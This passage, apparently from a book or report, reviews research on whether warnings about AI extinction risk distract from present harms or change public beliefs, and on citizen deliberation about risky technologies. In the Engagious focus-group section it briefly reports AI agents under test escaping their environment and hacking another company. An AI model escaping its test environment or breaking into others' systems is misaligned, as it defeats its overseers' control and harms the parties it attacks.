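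An obvious objection is that people could use this reasoning to forbid almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story by Bostrom in which an unarmed mugger asks for a man's wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a magical reward. If the man gives the promise any chance of being true, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet seems worthwhile. In the same way, anyone could stop any project by claiming it had a tiny chance of destroying the universe.

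Price accepts that this worry is reasonable, but answers that people have to consider who is raising the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This is a good answer to a critic who thinks the researchers are roughly competent to judge. It won't persuade Bender, who disputes that they are the right experts, so the disagreement still depends on whose judgement to trust.

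The objection is also weaker if the low threshold is for giving a risk attention, not for banning a technology. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a test before considering surgery. One chance in 20,000 of extinction would easily justify paying for research and inspections. It is harder to say whether it would justify halting a technology that might also cure diseases, because a false alarm could then cause deaths too.

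Sunstein complained that people forget the odds when an outcome frightens them. Price has nearly the opposite complaint, that educated people forget how bad an outcome would be once they have decided it is unlikely. Both want people to consider an outcome's likelihood and severity together.

Even so, the warnings may do harm, because a risk that deserves attention can still get too much of it. Price asks why people can't care about both kinds of harm, but *Nature*'s editors worried that in practice they don't.

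### Do people forget about present harms?

Political scientists call this worry the distraction hypothesis. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom could take part twice. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

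Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi collected real news headlines with their opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Each participant saw five headlines about existential risks, five about immediate risks, five about benefits, or none at all. Then everyone rated various outcomes of AI in up to three ways:

- Capability: how likely AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
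- Likelihood: how likely the outcome was within ten years.
- Impact: how significant it would be if it happened.

The first experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi realised that it mixed up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those separately in the second experiment and used all three questions in the third.

They had also preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they wrote down their predictions before collecting the data. With so many tests, a few will look like discoveries by luck alone, so they adjusted the results for this. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. P is the chance of a difference at least this big if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

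| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
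| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, without making them think it was less capable of causing bias, misinformation or job losses. In the first experiment, the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing these immediate harms too. People rated the immediate risks as more likely than the existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read.

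In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, a fall of 0.42. Critics would predict this, since losing a job may look minor next to the end of the world. After adjustment, the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The same headlines also seemed to make people think immediate harms were more likely, but that finding was weaker.

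The fall did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger. A rough calculation from its published figures puts the true effect on impact between a drop of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a small distraction effect is possible, but one as large as 0.42 looks unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more careful claim than the one in their title, that the narratives do not distract.

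Participants also rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which is strange if the existential risks include human extinction. Perhaps the scale was too short, since someone who rates mass unemployment nine out of ten can rate extinction only one point higher. Or many participants may never have really imagined extinction.

A more serious limit of the design is that Hoes and Gilardi asked every participant about immediate harms, such as biased software, and so reminded them of those harms. People who read an article about extinction in ordinary life don't usually get that reminder. An editor who runs a story about extinction may also leave out one about wrongful arrests, but the five headlines in the survey didn't displace any other coverage. The critics were also at least as worried about regulators and funders as about newspaper readers.

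### Money, laws and newsrooms

Swoboda and colleagues looked at some of what the experiments left out. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so they had some stake in the answer. They divided the critics' case into four supposed effects of extinction talk and asked whether each had happened, whether the talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

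On investment, they found that funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. They thought the release of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation, because it both excited investors and alarmed researchers. On the influence of executives, they noted that academics, politicians and charities had also signed the 2023 statement, and that rich companies get a hearing in most policy debates.

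They also doubted that companies were steering the conversation towards the distant future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This shows that companies respond to embarrassing present-day failures, though we can't infer from it what they say to legislators in private.

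Their evidence on legislation is better. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. If talk of extinction had distracted lawmakers from present harms, one would expect closer to the opposite. But these are only two governments, and nobody knows how many more laws on present harms they would have passed if extinction had never come up.

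Swoboda and colleagues relied on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald for evidence about charitable funding and public interest. Grunewald found that AI ethics organisations were still getting funding and that Google searches on the subject had held steady or grown. These findings rule out a collapse in funding but not a smaller shift, because total funding can rise even while a particular foundation moves its money from AI ethics to extinction risk.

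They conceded that some trade-offs are real. A regulator who worries about bias may want companies to clean up their training data, while one who worries about losing control of AI may think that a waste of time. Other measures serve both purposes. A general ban on nuclear tests in 1953, for example, would have kept fallout off the sheep farms of Utah and slowed the arms race.

There is least evidence about newsrooms. Search figures measure what readers looked for, which may differ from what editors chose to print. Ball's complaint about the coverage of Coxon is plausible, given the amount of coverage in September 2026, but a surge in one kind of story doesn't show that another kind became rarer. To find out, someone would have to count the articles on wrongful arrests, deepfakes and job losses before and after a big extinction story, and compare them with what else was in the news.

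## Do warnings change what people believe?

Both critics of extinction warnings and the people who issue them tend to assume that a frightening film, book or article changes the minds of those who see it. Researchers have tested this several times. The largest test came thirty years after Operation Candor, when an American television network broadcast roughly the message that Eisenhower had thought too gloomy, and social scientists telephoned people to find out how it had affected them.

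### The Day After

*The Day After*, which ABC showed on 20 November 1983, follows a doctor, a farming family and some airmen in Kansas and Missouri through a nuclear war and its aftermath. Missiles destroy Kansas City, livestock die in the fields, and survivors lose their teeth and hair. None of the characters expresses a political opinion. The film drew more viewers than any earlier television film. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’*, puts the audience at about 100 million, while other estimates are nearer 80 million.

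The arguments before the film aired closely resembled those of 1953. Its director, Nicholas Meyer, said he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head". Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties and vigils because they expected the film to win people over. The publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Doctors who opposed nuclear weapons kept the next day free to help distraught viewers.

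Very little of this came about. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran random national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. They also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. They found no shift in views on armaments or nuclear war, and no new movement against nuclear weapons. Hotlines for upset viewers received few calls. The one surprise was that the film helped President Reagan, which they called a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, after the rise in support that leaders often get when their country seems to be in danger.

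Explanations for Reagan's gain are guesswork. As soon as the film ended, ABC interviewed his secretary of state, George Shultz, who said that the United States had nuclear weapons only to make sure that nobody used them. The film had shown a danger without proposing a policy, so many viewers may have found the government's existing policy a reasonable answer.

Dozens of other researchers studied the broadcast, and the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed their work in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). Study after study found that views on arms control and defence spending did not change, in samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole country and at intervals ranging from minutes to months. Fiske pointed out that 77 per cent of Americans already wanted both superpowers to freeze their arsenals, which left little room for change, and that the film did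 not discuss how to prevent a war. The result is therefore a poor guide to how viewers would respond to a film that argued for a policy most of them had never considered, such as an international limit on the computing power used to train AI.

After the film, people thought about nuclear war more often, and they expected fewer survivors, less food and medical care, and a smaller chance of rebuilding the country. The extra thinking wore off after several weeks. Some people called a toll-free number or contacted antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information.

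Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought that opinion polls had missed much of the film's effect because their questions were mainly about government policy. They surveyed households two weeks before *The Day After* was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower, were less keen to survive one, and had less faith that anything they did could help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

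Oddly, people became more willing to act but less convinced that acting would help. Perhaps fear caused both changes. Or perhaps it was just easy to tell an interviewer they would act, since Congress and the White House received no flood of mail.

Schofield and Pavelchak also disagree with Fiske, finding changes in both people's sense of their own political power and how likely they thought a war was. Fiske's review reported essentially no effect on either. She had drawn partly on their earlier papers, so the dispute may be about how to analyse some of the same answers.

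Many of the changes appeared among people who had not watched the film. The publicity probably reached them, but so did other news. Three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva, which could also have made people more pessimistic. Researchers had no comparison group that had missed both the film and its publicity.

*Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, a master's thesis (Powell, 2023), however, found that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film appeared. It was falling despite a widely read magazine article, published three weeks before the film, in which the astronomer Carl Sagan explained that smoke from burning cities might block out the sun and ruin the world's harvests.

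Powell also borrows a distinction from Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman, who studied surveys of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984. Students who often worried about nuclear war tended to take an interest in politics, while those who thought humanity would probably be annihilated tended to withdraw from it. The two attitudes were uncorrelated, so a warning might produce one without the other. Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents seem to have developed a little of both.

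### The viewer in the White House

Reagan, who could do more about nuclear war than all the other viewers, wrote in his memoirs that the film "left me greatly depressed". According to Overpeck, it persuaded him that nobody could win a nuclear war. But in public, two days after the broadcast, he said that the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know" and that the purpose of his existing policy was to prevent such a war.

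Reagan then sped up research on missile defence and went ahead with plans to put new missiles in Europe. In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that scrapped those missiles. By then the Soviet Union had a new leader and much else had changed, so nobody can work out how much the film contributed. The film was made for the general public, so its effect on Reagan does not favour warning insiders over warning the public.

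The film moved Reagan, who concluded that he had been right all along. Ordinary viewers did the same. A television news programme followed two families who had demonstrated on opposite sides of the nuclear argument. The Levys, who supported deterrence, said the film was propaganda meant to make Americans disarm. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, thought it was a rebuke to anyone who had been complacent. Neither family could point to a scene that supported or undermined its position.

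### An evening at Harvard

A lecture reaches far fewer people than a film, but the audience can respond. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. The audience had the last 13 minutes.

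*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a survey in which people answered the same questions on their phones before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Among the 89 people whose two sets of answers were matched, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and most gave the same answer both times.

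| How much they had heard about the subject | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

Nine of the 15 people who knew a little raised their estimates by an average of about 20 points, roughly one step on the seven-step scale. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. Two people are too few to show that experts became less worried, but the general tendency for people who already knew more to change their estimates less is unlikely to be chance.

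Before the event, how much people had read made no clear difference to their estimates. Afterwards, those who had read least tended to give the highest estimates. Their confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Newcomers may have had the most reason to change their minds because they were hearing the arguments for the first time, while experts had already taken those arguments into account. Or newcomers may have been easier to sway because they didn't know the counterarguments. The rise in confidence fits both explanations, since people usually feel surer after an hour with either a good teacher or a persuasive speaker.

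The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Its median estimate before the talk was already about 50 per cent, ten times the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Soares had written the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study with the moderator. The results cover about half of the roughly 180 people who attended. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they would include anyone who left early because they were unimpressed. The study had no comparison group and no follow-up a month later, by which time some of the effect might have faded, judging by *The Day After*.

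The survey also measured the effect of an hour with one of the book's authors, which may differ from the effect of reading the book. Sales figures don't show whether the book changes minds, since many buyers of a book like this already agree with it. There does not seem to be a published before-and-after survey of its readers, or of audiences for the films about AI that came out in 2025 and 2026.

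### Articles, executives and a real incident

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether people see AI differently when writers describe it as thinking and making decisions. They paid Americans to read short packets of articles with or without this language, and it made little or no difference. Seymour complained about researchers who write that a model "wants" something, but the choice of verb seems to matter less to ordinary readers than he might fear, at least in a single sitting.

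To check that reading could change anyone's views so quickly, Hou and colleagues gave 97 other people a packet they labelled "Doomsday", with excerpts from three published pieces about catastrophic risks. One piece compared AI to nuclear weapons. Afterwards these readers thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing.

Hou and colleagues reported the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if readers' views had changed than if they had not. The factor for safety testing was about 37. These factors measure how sure we can be that views changed at all, so even a tiny change can produce a huge factor if it is consistent enough. The answers about whether humans might lose control of AI were too unclear to show a change or rule one out.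 Views about replacing human workers hardly changed.

The result on society is the more reliable of the two. Readers answered the same question about society before and after, but different questions about testing, so some of the apparent loss of confidence may come from the change in questions. Hou and colleagues also compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, so taking part may itself have had some effect.

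If the findings hold up, three articles about catastrophe made people view AI in general more negatively but did not clearly make them more afraid of the catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, so short texts can sometimes change that specific belief too.

Who gives the warning also seems to matter. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripted messages about AI to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The first script argued that catastrophic risks deserved attention because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

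Between the two rounds, full details emerged of how AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked into another company. Engagious cut the executives from the script and told that story instead. Most participants had not heard it, and many were horrified. Conservatives who had dismissed the danger as fearmongering now found it plausible.

That makes sense, because conservatives had no particular reason to trust the heads of technology companies, and critics across the political spectrum suspect that those companies' warnings are advertising. A break-in provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. It also gives a little of the feedback that existential risks usually lack, although it is better evidence that safeguards fail than that a later failure would kill everyone.

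Engagious gave no figures and did not say how many people took part. Between the rounds, it also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people stupid, which participants had disliked, with a claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. The firm was looking for a message that would win support for regulation, and it said that the opposing, optimistic script contained "a wide variety of weak arguments". Participants in the first round had supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the incident may have changed people's reasons for supporting regulation more than their level of support.

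### Fear and something to do about it

Psychologists have far more evidence about everyday health warnings, such as those telling people to stop smoking or get a tetanus jab, which they call fear appeals. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people in total. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommended action by 0.29 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a typical person who got the frightening message ended up closer to its advice than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

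Fear appeals worked better when they also assured people that the recommended action would help or that they were capable of taking it. With such a statement, strong fear appeals beat weak ones by 0.43 standard deviations, which would put the typical recipient ahead of about 67 per cent of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals without this reassurance still worked, but less well. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, although one theory had predicted that they would without reassurance. They also found no support for the old idea that people stop paying attention when a message is too frightening.

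In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) separated reassurance that an action works ("The vaccine prevents tetanus") from reassurance that the person can do it ("Getting the vaccine is easy"). Messages that said the action worked had a clearly larger average effect (0.35) than messages that didn't mention this (0.18). Messages that said the action was easy did no better than messages that left this out.

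Campaigners could take this as advice to say that their remedy works. That is easy with tetanus, but nobody knows whether an AI treaty would hold, and people who hear only that it would are poorly equipped to debate it. Bigsby and Albarracín also found that messages casting doubt on the recommended action had an average effect of 0.23, no worse than saying nothing about whether it works. Campaigners who admit that a remedy might fail lose the benefit of promising success, but they may not do any further damage. Only 17 of the comparisons tested this, so the evidence is limited.

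Health made up 80 per cent of the comparisons. The 11 about the environment or society had an average effect of just 0.06, or about 52 per cent on the bell-curve measure, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. Distance from everyday life is probably part of the explanation, but not all of it, because messages about dental hygiene had an effect of only 0.10. A tetanus jab protects the person who has it even if nobody else has one. Sagan's article on the freezing of the planet came with a box headed "Something you can do", which suggested writing to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, but a letter helps only if many others write too and someone in power takes notice.

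Most of this research also records what people say they will do without checking whether they do it. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covered 54 articles, only one of which measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people had the tetanus vaccine.

Fiske's description of antinuclear activists fits the findings on reassurance. Their opinions were only somewhat stronger than everyone else's, but they thought about nuclear war every day and believed that citizens acting together could prevent it. It isn't clear whether this belief came before the activism, since people who join a campaign probably come to believe in campaigning. But if the belief does lead people to act, a film that leaves its audience feeling more helpless, as *The Day After* apparently did, is a poor way to recruit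 activists.

### When balanced information drives people apart

A fear appeal gives only one side, whereas supporters of informed debate want people to hear both. Kahan's group tested what happens when they do, using nanotechnology as the subject. Drexler and Joy had both warned about nanotechnology, but the experiment dealt with more ordinary risks than theirs. In December 2006, more than 80 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Among those familiar with it, 81 per cent thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. Some researchers inferred that the public would view it more favourably after learning more.

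In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) divided about 1,850 people into two groups. Both read a neutral description of nanotechnology. One group also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as better medicines and stain-resistant clothes, and another on possible risks, such as harm to people who breathed in tiny particles. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits from 1 to 4, with higher numbers meaning greater benefits.

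| | Description only | With both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

Hierarchical individualists respect authority and like free markets. Egalitarian communitarians care more about equality and shared responsibility, and tend to distrust big business. The two groups started out with similar views but moved in opposite directions after reading the same two paragraphs, so the average for the whole sample barely changed. A pollster who looked only at that average would have concluded that the information had no effect. Some of the flat results for *The Day After* could hide similar shifts, with families like the Levys and the Bartons moving in opposite directions.

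The experiment also explains why people who knew about nanotechnology liked it. They were less worried than others about guns, mad cow disease and the internet too, and learning about nanotechnology can't have caused that. More likely, the same outlook made them relaxed about risk and curious about new technology.

These changes were small, about a sixth of a point on a scale from 1 to 4, and Kahan and colleagues used a statistical test that makes it easier to confirm a change in the direction they had predicted. They published the experiment in *Nature Nanotechnology* as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). They feared that nanotechnology would become as divisive as nuclear power. It never did, perhaps because hardly anyone discussed it enough to learn which side they were expected to take.

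*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes two follow-up studies that looked for ways to prevent such a split. In one, people read arguments attributed to fictional experts who seemed to hold particular values. They tended to side with the expert whose values resembled their own, whatever that expert said about nanotechnology. When experts who shared their values appeared on both sides, people's opinions moved closer together, possibly because they could no longer rely on who was speaking and had to consider the arguments.

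The other study varied the example in the text. When the text focused on consumer goods, people who admired business saw more benefits and people who distrusted it saw more risks. When it focused on monitoring pollution, the pattern reversed. An example about companies making money by cleaning up the environment was meant to appeal to both groups, but it didn't. Texts about using nanotechnology to remove arsenic from water or guard against biological weapons made people more nervous about nanotechnology, as though their fear of those threats had spread to the technology.

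For AI, these results suggest that a debate between a worried left-wing academic and an optimistic businessman could divide an audience more than the arguments alone would. Swapping their views might reduce that division, but nobody has shown that this works outside the laboratory, as Kahan and Rejeski noted.

### Persuasion and understanding

Almost all of these researchers measured whether people had changed their views, and usually whether those views had become closer to the message. That is the right test for a vaccination campaign but the wrong one for informed debate, because someone who becomes less worried after hearing the evidence may still have understood it.

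*The Day After* failed to change viewers' opinions about the arms race, but it taught them something true and important. After the film, they were more pessimistic about shelters, food and medical care in a nuclear war. In the early 1980s Thomas K. Jones, an official at the Defense Department, had assured Americans that everyone would survive such a war "if there are enough shovels to go around". His idea was that people could dig holes and cover them with doors and earth. A 1979 report for Congress had doubted that any plans to help survivors would be effective. The film brought viewers' beliefs closer to the report's assessment than to Jones's.

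The Harvard event looks much more successful as persuasion, but its effect on understanding is hard to judge. Kestin and Soares did not ask anyone to explain Soares's argument, give the best reply to it or name a policy that might reduce the risk. An attendee whose estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent may have grasped a new point or simply liked the speaker. There is also no agreed correct answer to compare the estimate with. Similarly, the people in Kahan's experiment whose views diverged may have misread the two paragraphs to suit themselves, or they may have read them accurately and cared about different things.

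Measuring understanding directly would not be difficult. Researchers could ask people, before an event and again a month later, what the main proposals are, what each would cost and what a sensible opponent would say about them. Hou and colleagues came closest, but they tested their readers' comprehension of the articles only to exclude the answers of anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine questions right.

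## Can ordinary people judge a dangerous technology once informed?

The people who heard Nate Soares at Harvard had chosen to come, and they had about an hour. A deliberative forum recruits people who might never have gone to such an event and gives them days or months. Organisers have run more than 1,000 of these forums worldwide, according to DemocracyNext, which promotes them.

### How a deliberative forum works

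James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, runs a well-known kind of forum called a Deliberative Poll. Suppose a government wants to know what informed citizens would think of a ban on experiments that make bird flu more contagious. Organisers would go through roughly these steps:

1. They invite people at random and check that the group resembles the population in age, education and so on. At an open meeting, campaigners could fill the room. Organisers often pay people for their time, because otherwise those who can't afford a free weekend would stay at home.
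2. They send everyone a briefing with the case for and against each option. People who disagree about the subject check it first, so that neither side gets to choose the facts.
3. Participants talk in small groups with a neutral moderator. This gives quiet people time to speak and makes it harder for one confident person to take over.
4. Each group writes questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. The experts then can't stick to the points they would prefer to discuss, and if one of them makes a weak claim, another is there to challenge it.
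5. Everyone answers the same confidential survey before and after. Because nobody sees anyone else's answers, there is less pressure to go along with the group.

Organisers may also survey a control group of similar people who didn't attend. If support for the ban rises by 12 points among participants and by 5 points in the control group, the forum probably accounts for about 7 points of the participants' increase, and the news for the other 5.

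A citizens' assembly or citizens' jury instead ends with members writing recommendations together and voting on them. A government can act on recommendations more easily than on survey results, but members have to negotiate in front of one another, which brings back some of the pressure to agree.

Judging by the nanotechnology experiment, a briefing alone is not enough. People's opinions moved further apart after they read two balanced paragraphs, with no chance to ask questions or hear other people's reasons.

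### The Cambridge review board

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. They usually put the genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain might escape and cause a new disease. Scientists paused the riskiest experiments in 1974. The next year about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to draft safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, turned these into guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to the strictest, P4.

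In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, and a local newspaper ran the story under the headline "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been feuding with the university for years, called public hearings. Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) quotes him warning that something could crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein", and asking scientists to guarantee that there was no risk. His demand could serve as an example of what Sunstein calls probability neglect. Another councillor, Saundra Graham, wondered why non-scientists had been given the problem.

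In July the council voted 5–4 to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). The council later extended the halt. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

Sullivan picked nine residents as members himself and explained his choice in a City of Cambridge letter of August 1976. Some people had suggested a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a board of scientists. He rejected that too, since disagreement among scientists had caused the city's problem, and he doubted he could find any who knew the subject and had not already made up their minds.

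They included a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor, a businessman who had once been mayor, and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught at Tufts University. The city's health commissioner was the first chair but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, leaving four men and four women to vote. None of them did research in biology. But a lottery would rarely put an infectious disease specialist and two former city councillors on a board of eight, so the board is better evidence of what capable outsiders can do than of what a random sample can.

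The board met for more than four months and heard 75 hours of testimony from NIH officials, leading supporters of the research, critics and laboratory technicians (Park and Thacher, 1977, *Dealing With Experts*). It could hire consultants, ask for reports from the biosafety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and look at laboratory plans. Members thought of themselves as a citizens' court. They wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*).

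A board with that standard might easily have recommended a ban, especially as it found that nobody properly knew either the risks or the benefits, as The Economist's *One city's concern* reported. Instead, in January 1977 its members agreed to let P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions:

- P3 experiments had to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survived outside a laboratory.
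- Nobody could do experiments that needed P4 containment.
- Laboratories had to monitor their workers' health and check whether altered organisms were surviving and escaping.
- A new city committee would oversee all the research.

The board also noticed two gaps in the national rules. The guidelines applied only to researchers with NIH funding, so the board urged the federal government to extend them to industry. They also focused on short-term dangers, so the board asked for a national register of laboratory workers to help doctors spot diseases that took years to appear. Krimsky, who was judging his own work, thought the board had disproved the belief that citizens couldn't grasp a complex technical debate.

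Scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, said that the board had educated itself well and "exercised sober judgement", according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* in Harvard's student newspaper. Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported the research, was also impressed, but had one reservation about the weakened strain, because he thought the board's conditions for P3 work would have been safe enough for P4 work. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor, who by then chaired the board, replied that the extra caution was little trouble for researchers.

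The restrictions caused more trouble than Hayes thought. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to the university's provost that Cambridge had forbidden experiments that the NIH allowed. Walter Gilbert of Harvard did some of his gene cloning at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory, to avoid delays at home.

In February the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then passed the board's recommendations unanimously, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Vellucci voted for them too, but filed an affidavit stating that he still opposed the research.

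Praise from opponents and supporters suggests that the board was fair, but it doesn't show that the board was right. We can judge that from the fifty years since. Recombinant DNA has caused no known public health crisis anywhere (Cambridge Day, 2026), and the NIH relaxed its guidelines so far that Harvard never needed the P3 laboratory. In hindsight, the board was a little too strict, but it judged the risk much more accurately than the mayor did.

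Scheffler also compares Cambridge with neighbouring Somerville, which had no such board and no rules. In 1981 a new company, the Genetics Institute, wanted to open a laboratory in Somerville. One of its founders, the Harvard biochemist Mark Ptashne, said he was willing to swallow anything it made. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan and were not reassured. The city would not issue a permit, and the company eventually settled in Cambridge. Another company, Biogen, had already chosen Cambridge despite its stricter rules, partly because "the battle has been fought" there. Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, so we can't credit the board with all of this, but its rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

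### "GM Nation?"

In 2003, while the British government was deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially, it paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?". The debate was meant to reach as many people as possible, whereas Cambridge had given a few people months to learn about the subject. According to the Open University, the debate included six regional events and between 400 and 700 smaller meetings that anyone could attend. People returned about 37,000 feedback forms.

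More than half of those who filled in the forms wanted GM crops never to be grown in Britain, and about 2 per cent found them acceptable whatever the circumstances. But people who already felt strongly about GM crops were the most likely to give up an evening to discuss them. The professor who chaired the debate's steering board admitted that open meetings would inevitably miss the average member of the public, according to a press report kept by GMWatch, a site that campaigns against GM crops.

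The organisers had foreseen this problem and recruited ten small discussion groups that excluded people already active in the argument. Each group met twice, about two weeks apart, and its members looked into the subject in between. They started out less hostile and less certain than the people at the open meetings. The steering board reported that by the end the members were more willing to accept some benefits, such as new medicines and help for poor countries, but also more worried about the risks.

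The members of these groups learned enough to tell one use of the technology from another, which made them warier of some uses and more open to others. This is evidence against the hope many scientists had at the time that people would stop objecting to GM crops once they understood them. However, fewer than 80 people took part, and they chose their own reading between meetings, so they may have seen a good deal of campaign material.

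The independent academics who carried out the official evaluation couldn't tell from the feedback forms what the country thought, so they commissioned a survey from the polling company MORI as the debate ended. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) says that only 36 per cent of people opposed GM food and 13 per cent supported it, while about two in five did neither. But 85 per cent thought too little was known about its long-term effects on health.

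Nick Pidgeon, who helped evaluate the "GM Nation?" debate, concluded that it had correctly shown widespread concern and a desire for independent regulation, but had probably exaggerated outright opposition. The exaggeration was larger than it appears from the figures, because someone can oppose GM food without wanting a permanent ban on the crops.

A random sample of 37,000 people would have had a margin of error of about half a percentage point. But the people who filled in these 37,000 forms had selected themselves, so the result was badly off, and collecting another 37,000 forms in the same way would not have helped.

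Officials rarely evaluate such exercises as carefully as they did this one. Rowe and colleagues (2008), who took part in the evaluation, wrote that public engagement is seldom evaluated at all, and that the evidence is generally poor when it is. This is a reason for caution when organisers call their own forums a success.

### Citizen panels on AI

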